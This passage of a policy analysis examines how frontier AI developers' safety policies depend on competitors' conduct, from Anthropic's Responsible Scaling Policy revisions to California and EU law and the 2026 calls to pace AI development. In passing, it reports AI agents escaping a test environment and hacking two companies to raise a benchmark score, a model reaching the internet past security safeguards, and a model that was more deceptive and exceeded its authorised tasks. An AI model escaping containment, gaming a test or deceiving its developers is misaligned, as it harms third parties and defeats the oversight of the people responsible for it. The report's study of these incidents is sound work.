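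### Whether the old promise was binding

The angriest reactions to version 3.0 were about the promise it dropped. Many people inside and outside Anthropic had understood the old policy as a commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors carried on. In an online discussion after the change, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when employees had compared the policy to being tied to a mast. According to this critic, employees said outsiders should hold the company to the policy, rather than to any vaguer assurances about not advancing the frontier. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

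Holden Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the rewrite. He agreed that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and he held the company responsible for that. But he had always expected the first policy to change a great deal, and would never have agreed that only the details could change. Other large projects he had worked on had ended up barely resembling the original pitch, and he saw no reason why a completely new kind of risk management should be different.

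His main practical argument was that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had once thought. AI changes quickly, and a rule written years earlier can force a company to spend effort on something that no longer does much for safety. He also thought the old policy had created bad incentives around declaring that a model had crossed one of the weapons thresholds. Any threshold that triggers a burdensome response has this problem, because the people who run the tests know the consequences of a positive result. They have less reason to avoid a finding if it leads to a published report instead of a pause.

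A critic replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause. The critic seems right about the size of the change. Karnofsky's point about incentives supports better tests, outside testers or a more flexible response, but Anthropic could adopt any of these without making its duty to delay depend on competitors. The case for that step therefore rests on the collective action argument alone.

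Karnofsky also argued that voluntary policies had not built the political support he had hoped for. He had wanted them to lead to laws that slowed AI development when safety required it, but support for such laws was much weaker than he wanted. He thought the situation might have been different if governments had been willing to treat AI like nuclear power. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called the policies "pauses done right" in 2023, similarly said that his case for them had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. In his view, version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

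Critics objected that Anthropic was treating political will as something it could not change. They argued that if competition was forcing the company to give up useful safety measures, its leaders should be telling the public so and asking for help. Anthropic staff could point to the new Risk Reports and the published industry recommendations, in which the company tells governments what it thinks they should require. The criticism has since lost some of its force because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for legislation, most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

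Regulation had partly succeeded. Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law like California's, which lets each developer choose its own thresholds, doesn't replace a promise to stop.

There is good evidence that Karnofsky never favoured an unconditional promise. In an earlier report on if-then commitments, he had suggested that they could include "escape clauses" for cases where a developer that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. Even the critic who remembered the talk of masts said that Karnofsky's own remarks had been clear and consistent. The critic objected to what other employees had said, and to the old policy, which mentioned careless rivals only in a footnote.

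Another critic argued that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment, and that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. This goes too far, because the old policy made changes harder. Anthropic had to get board approval, publish the new version in advance and face the sort of anger that followed in February 2026. Such obstacles make a voluntary promise partly credible. In this case they were not enough, and Anthropic gave up the promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

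### Lower safeguards as the default

The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals. Version 3.0 made that condition more visible, but the more important change, according to Williams and Freund, is that the default moved from high safeguards to lower ones. Anthropic used to need a reason to lower its safeguards, but now it doesn't have to meet the higher standard until it has evidence about its competitors. The effect is clearest for a model that has reached the most dangerous level.

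| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Required Safeguards, or no model | A strong safety argument, or delay |
| All relevant competitors are careful | Required Safeguards, or no model | Match them, or delay |
| One relevant competitor is careless | Required Safeguards, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | Anthropic's own plans and a Risk Report |
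| Anthropic can't tell | Required Safeguards, or no model | Anthropic's own plans and a Risk Report |

The last row probably matters most, because companies keep so much about their models and safeguards confidential. If Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the new policy lets it continue development, whereas the old one required it to keep its safeguards regardless. Anthropic also has less reason to investigate, since strong evidence that its competitors are careful can only add to its obligations. Careful competitors would therefore have to volunteer the evidence, and they might hesitate to reveal confidential information in return for a promise that could lapse because of one careless company.

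The new policy has an advantage for rivals. A conditional promise that Anthropic intends to keep could be more useful to a company deciding whether to be careful than an unconditional one that Anthropic would abandon under pressure. But Anthropic is asking rivals to believe the new promise just after dropping an older one, which is unlikely to have raised their confidence.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

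Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the three scenarios and their standards of evidence unchanged, but changes elsewhere in the policy affect when the scenarios apply and who can check Anthropic's decisions.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and added a statement about pausing in other cases |
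| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the automated research threshold and changed who sees unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.1 added a statement that the commitments about competitors don't prevent Anthropic from holding back in other circumstances. Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer even where the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic correctly called this a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The statement gives rivals little assurance because it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

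On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay could last more than six weeks if Amodei isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

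Version 3.2 lets the trustees ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, including one that relies on marginal risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to arrange a review only if a report covered highly capable models and left out information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. Version 3.4 reduced openness within the company by requiring Anthropic to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Fewer people can therefore notice if the public version is misleading, though Anthropic must now disclose that it has made each redaction.

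The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 has a fixed baseline, so unlike Meta's threshold, it doesn't change when rivals release new models. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Version 3.3 suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The threshold for automated AI research matters more to the promises about competitors, because it defines a highly capable model. Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could double in speed, with two years' progress made in one, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would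 grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year of doubled progress. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

Version 3.4 also excludes a case that had troubled Anthropic's staff. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but a shortage of chips or new ideas halves it, leaving progress at its usual rate. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing AI progress. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it means a model could be doing a very large share of a company's research without triggering either commitment to delay.

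Anthropic has found this definition difficult to apply even to itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

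On November 10 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that a day earlier Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic believes it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model for the purposes of its promises about competitors.

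If it does, Anthropic has to ask the same question about every leading competitor. METR had extensive private data and still couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the line in July. Anthropic would have to judge from outside whether OpenAI or Google had crossed it, and then whether their safeguards were strong enough. Without an inspector with access to several companies, Anthropic may rarely have the "strong evidence" that its matching clause requires.

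Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

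## 2025 to 2026: whether the clauses were used and what the law requires

By early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor-dependent clause, either to lower its safeguards or to hold back. How strongly this suggests that the clauses went unused depends on whether outsiders would have learned of their use.

| Clause | In force | Known use | Would outsiders learn of its use? |
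|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing | Since 2018 | None | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic's emergency exception | 2023 to 2024 | None | Probably, through a policy change |
| Anthropic's footnote on careless rivals | October 2024 to February 2026 | None | Probably, through a policy change |
| Google DeepMind's conditions | Since February 2025 | None | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI's marginal risk clause | Since April 2025 | None | Yes, if OpenAI follows it |
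| Anthropic's three commitments | Since February 2026 | None | Not necessarily |

### Releases that might have triggered OpenAI's clause

OpenAI has had at least one plausible occasion to use its marginal risk clause, which applies when a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card. When it published one in August, it reported expert-level results on biology tests and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. For about six weeks, xAI sold a model that may well have been High in biology without giving an official account of its safeguards.

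OpenAI did not relax its safeguards in response. On July 17, it treated one of its products, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology for the first time and applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

The standard of proof may be one reason OpenAI didn't cite xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the product had crossed the threshold. To cite Grok 4, it would have had to "rigorously confirm" that the model had crossed it. A rival's model could therefore be as capable as OpenAI's and still not meet the trigger.

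Models with downloadable weights are easier to cite, because anyone can test them. They have usually trailed the best closed models by some months, so by late 2026 some of them had probably passed the level at which OpenAI began taking precautions in 2025. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment in response to these models either.

OpenAI has, however, considered rivals' models in a release decision. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's model card, even this version did not reach the company's High capability threshold. The researchers also found that on most biology tests at least one open-weight model from another developer came close to matching it, which counted in favour of release.

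This is marginal risk reasoning, but it didn't involve the marginal risk clause, because a model below High doesn't need the safeguards that the clause lets OpenAI lower. It is a fairly good use of the argument, for the same reasons as Microsoft's comparison with downloadable models, and OpenAI published the results.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports concluded

Anthropic's current policy requires its board and its outside trustees to approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Neither of the first two reports seems to have needed this approval, because Anthropic rated the risks as low in both.

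In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated sabotage by its models and help with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and help with new types as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier let it do useful things, such as advising governments and making safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy.

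Competitors affect the benefit side of that argument, because Anthropic counted only the good it does beyond what the industry would do without it. It didn't need to argue that its models were harmless compared with other companies' models. But it warned that the discussion of benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose. In that case, the choice between the two arguments would decide whether the trustees have a veto.

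Anthropic assesses marginal risk in these reports anyway, alongside what it calls absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of Anthropic's own conduct, but it can be far from the actual risk. For example, if Anthropic's models create a 0.2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and those of four other developers create 2 percent each, the real total is about 8 percent, but Anthropic's measure gives 1 percent. The policy's extra requirements for marginal risk arguments apply when the industry-wide risk from "AI systems such as ours" is high, so they might not be triggered even if most other developers are careless.

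Anthropic also cautioned that by building powerful models, it may help other developers catch up, including some that may have weaker safeguards. Those developers can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that there is money in AI. Competitor-dependent clauses are written as if rivals' progress were independent of the company, which may be partly responsible for it.

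METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited problems with the sample and the framing of the questions, as well as METR's earlier finding that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

The second report came out on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before, and again found that its work passed the cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz would have called the misalignment risk "medium". These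 ratings have no strict definitions, so a company that wanted to avoid the marginal risk procedure would have considerable room to do so. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its ratings for that reason, and it did raise the one for misalignment.

The August report also revealed a large gap in Anthropic's safeguards that was unrelated to competitors. For eleven months, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz writes that about 50,000 people were involved and that the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. Anthropic considered the risk low. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's own commitments require comparing safeguards across companies, and anyone doing so during those months would have wrongly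 assumed that Anthropic's filter was running for all its users. "Strong evidence" about a rival's safeguards will be hard to get if a company can be wrong about its own for most of a year.

Outside review could help, but it is still at an early stage. Mowshowitz notes that the trustees could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections under separate arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under the formal procedure in Anthropic's policy, reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely.

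### Whether Anthropic has declared itself in the lead

Anthropic does not appear to have declared itself in the lead, a step that could oblige it to delay its models. In August it held that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so it had no "highly capable" model and the commitment to delay didn't apply. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed that threshold.

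On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, which arguably satisfies the first half of the condition. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it has no such evidence.

The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted, Anthropic will have to arrange an outside review.

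### Holding back without a clause

Developers held back in 2026 for reasons that didn't depend on their rivals. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity abilities. This followed from the part of OpenAI's framework that concerns its own models.

The next month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

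These decisions are evidence against the bleakest view of the race, in which no company ever waits unless its rivals do. The GPT-6.1 decision is limited evidence, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to fix an assistant that deceived its users and exceeded its instructions, and the replacement came out about a month after the planned date. The clauses are meant for harder cases, where a model would sell well and the missing safeguard might take a year to develop. Slowing Astra over its hacking abilities is closer to such a case, because many honest customers value those abilities.

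Anthropic's decision not to release its "Model 2" is harder to interpret. The company described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its best released model, and told Axios that it was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse but does little to slow the race, since the developer can still use it for research. Axios quoted an analyst who thought Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if everyone else slowed down and it did not pause internally.

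That August, OpenAI was delaying a release over safety while Anthropic carried on with development. Anthropic had a matching clause meant for roughly this situation, but it didn't apply because Anthropic held that it had no highly capable model. OpenAI's caution about a single release would not have met the clause's other conditions either.

When Anthropic did pause releases on November 30, it doesn't seem to have presented this as an obligation under its commitments about competitors.

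### What the lack of recorded use can show

Suppose there is initially a 30 percent chance that a developer has lowered a safeguard because of a rival. If the developer would have announced this 90 percent of the time, the absence of an announcement reduces the chance to about 4 percent. If outsiders would have found out only 10 percent of the time, hearing nothing leaves it at about 28 percent.

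The first case is closer to Anthropic's 2024 footnote and OpenAI's marginal risk clause, which both involve some publicity. Anthropic has disclosed much smaller lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024, so it probably would have disclosed a deliberate loosening. The second case is closer to Google DeepMind's conditions and to section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework, which lets the company take rivals' models into account when judging whether safeguards are good enough. Outsiders know very little about whether either of these provisions has affected a decision.

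Even where a company's silence suggests that it hasn't used its exception, the silence doesn't show why. Perhaps no rival was careless enough, the evidence was too poor, or the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If so, the exceptions have never really been tested.

A developer can also loosen its safeguards by rewriting the rule instead of invoking an exception. Anthropic did this on a small scale on May 14, 2025. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. This lowered the standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, and Anthropic didn't have to show anything about a rival. Its explanation, which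 may be right, was that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's refusals, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

The rewrite of February 2026 was far larger. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first of the old policy's thresholds for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic dropped the old policy's promise just as it was becoming difficult to tell whether the promise's conditions applied. It gave other reasons for the rewrite, and the timing doesn't prove that the approaching threshold was the cause.

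OpenAI's framework changed in a similar way. The 2023 version tracked four areas of risk, including persuasion. The 2025 version introduced the marginal risk clause and dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. Someone who searched only for uses of the clause would miss this removal.

Mowshowitz no longer takes such frameworks literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold or find a way around it when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks developers have mostly made good release decisions but should be much slower to change a rule because of a pending event. On this view, rivals learn more from a company's record than from its clauses, but the record is a guide only to situations like those the company has already faced.

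### What California and the European Union require

Laws now limit some of this freedom. Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices. The two most important laws are California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025.

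| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Follow it, give it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed |
| Changes | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Keep a log and send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
| Unacceptable risk | The developer describes how it decides | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable under the developer's stated criteria |
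| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer has to describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment, but the law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A developer could include a clause in its framework that lets it loosen its commitments, and use that clause as written without breaking the law. It could also remove a safeguard from the framework and explain the change up to 30 days later, whereas Anthropic's first policy required notice in advance. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer with efficient methods might build a very capable model that the law doesn't cover.

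Two provisions do limit reliance on rivals. The first is the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes dangerous information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore disregard the risk of its model repeating a textbook's instructions for making a poison, but not instructions available only from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic made the same distinction in its 2023 footnote and later dropped it. However, the definition also requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, and a developer might argue that its model contributes little when a rival's is available.

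The second is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards and claimed that they were still more protective than a rival's, the claim would have to be true, or at least reasonable and made in good faith. This requirement gives outsiders more assurance than the clause alone. But only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and a million dollars is trivial for a frontier developer.

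The EU Code goes further because developers may not go ahead with developing a model or putting it on the market if its risks aren't acceptable. They must define tiers of risk, explain how they use these tiers to decide what is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. They write the criteria themselves but must justify them to a regulator that can see the full framework.

The Code mentions market analyses, including of what other models can do, as a source of information about risk. It also allows lighter treatment of a model that is at least as safe as an existing "reference" model. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the developer needs good information about it, which in practice favours comparisons with the developer's own earlier models. This reverses the usual marginal risk argument, because the comparison must be with a safe model rather than a careless rival's.

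The third place is a real exemption from the Code's commitment on security, which doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption is also much narrower than Google DeepMind's condition, under which a rival's weaker security can count even if nobody has stolen the rival's weights. But one company can still remove another's obligation by releasing a model's weights, and the exemption covers more models each time a more capable open-weight model comes out.

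Neither set of rules specifies whether a developer may accept more risk because a rival is careless. The Code comes closer to ruling this out, since it focuses on the risks from the developer's own model. In the earlier example, looser safeguards raised the yearly risk from OpenAI's model from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. If 0.5 was unacceptable before a rival's reckless release, it is hard to see why the release would make it acceptable, unless fewer attackers would use OpenAI's model as a result.

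### Where the companies put their clauses

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It contains no marginal risk clause. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards.

The legal framework is stricter in some respects than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, while the legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, part of what OpenAI dropped when it stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

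The marginal risk clause remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses for the most serious risks. If OpenAI invoked the clause, it would also have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework. That gives the clause a minimum standard it lacked in 2025, but the standard depends on judgment. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves a "holistic judgment", and the justification for accepting a risk draws on advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The same group weighs rivals' models under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework, and the legal framework's deployment rule shares that framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. Rivals could therefore influence the legal decision, even though the legal framework never mentions them in that role.

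Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy apart from its legal obligations. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over AI systems. Cyberattacks are not among the four main risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of the compliance framework came two months before the three commitments about competitors, so it could not have included them. Anthropic writes that its current policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that it will use separate documents for any that exceed or differ from the policy.

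The separation protects the public when a voluntary policy has a loosening clause, because that clause can't excuse the developer from what it promised in its legal framework. But SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework doesn't cover a matching clause in a voluntary policy unless the policy counts as part of that framework. If Anthropic failed to match careful competitors, those competitors would probably have no legal remedy, and California might have a case only if Anthropic had misled people about what it was doing.

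A developer could change this by putting a matching clause in its legal framework. California could then penalise a breach, and rivals would have more reason to believe the promise. The developer could still remove the clause later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

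## July to December 2026: proposals for restraint that binds every developer

Even if a matching clause had the force of law, it would bind only the developer that wrote it. In the second half of 2026, employees and then chief executives of frontier developers began to ask for restraint that would bind all those developers.

### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. By August 2 there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's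 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist now at Safe Superintelligence.

They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they reasoned that competition makes it difficult for any company or country to slow down alone, because others would race ahead. Pacing therefore has to be collective, and each participant needs a way to verify that the rest are complying.

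A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

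If the headline is right that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, verification won't be enough without penalties. The signatories' phrase "governance tools" could include penalties, but they did not say whether it does.

OpenAI supported the aim as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

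### Amodei's three steps

Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that the time for restraint had come, and gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face incident made Amodei worry that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

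He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He was not proposing to halt training.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
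| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get ongoing, employee-like access to a developer | Each developer | Anthropic committed to it alone and has begun |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government support | A voluntary accord, but no agreed limit on speed |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian states and ways to verify it | Governments | A US-China hotline for reporting incidents |

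Anthropic promised only the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. A developer with evaluators in its offices can still go as fast as it likes, so it gives up little if nobody follows. But this step could make the second one possible, since developers have little reason to agree on a limit if they can't check each other. Askell and colleagues had recommended this kind of gradual opening in 2019.

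### What the other chief executives promised

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace in "nine startling hours". Their endorsements differed greatly in substance.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his old warnings about AGI (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Neither appears to have promised a specific safeguard or delay in his reply. On November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Google may be managing that process carefully, but Amodei wanted to slow it.

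Altman went further in a statement that Kanchwala describes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He disclosed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any major round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Altman said that older policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focused on finished models, but much of the danger now arises during development. He welcomed independent auditors and saw no need to wait for new laws before starting.

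Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That is in tension with OpenAI's marginal risk clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards because a rival is careless. He could argue that using the clause under its three conditions would not be reckless. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the clause.

In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Like the company's pause in July, the delay followed a failure at OpenAI itself and didn't depend on an agreement with anyone.

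Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the competing companies set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a chief executive who wants to slow down will still tend to prefer rules that his own company can accept.

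The chief executives disagreed about what kind of body should oversee developers. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could immediately block the release of an AI system. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman favoured a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. A developer that agrees to "pacing" under one of these bodies may well not accept it under another.

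### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, answers part of Karpf's objection by proposing a law. Amodei sets out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both their release and their training.
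3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each developer.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
5. A developer whose model reached a capability threshold could not continue training or deploy it without matching progress on safety and security.

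For the fifth principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that developers use for AI research. According to CyberScoop, he was more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because developers would then gain from inventing better safeguards. A developer that solved its safety problems early could move on early, whereas a compute limit would slow every developer by a fixed amount.

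He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed shielding developers from lawsuits just because they had followed the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points. But he thought the best practices Anthropic hopes others will copy are still "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them might not make anyone safe.

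Anthropic began to follow some of the principles before any law required it. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next generation of models from November to at least January. It also paused the release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Constantin reports that it is moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. According to Parekh, Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

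The 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 he wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. The table shows the effect of this difference. The second column gives the maximum number of model generations possible in a year if each helps to build the next. The third gives the total wait for a developer that produces four new frontier models a year.

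| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Total wait with four new models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 56 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 240 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 360 days |

A 14-day wait would prevent an overnight chain reaction but would allow progress far faster than today's. It would set the developer back less than the third column suggests, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Still, Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If its competitors didn't wait, a developer might keep its place while waiting 56 days a year, but probably not while waiting 240.

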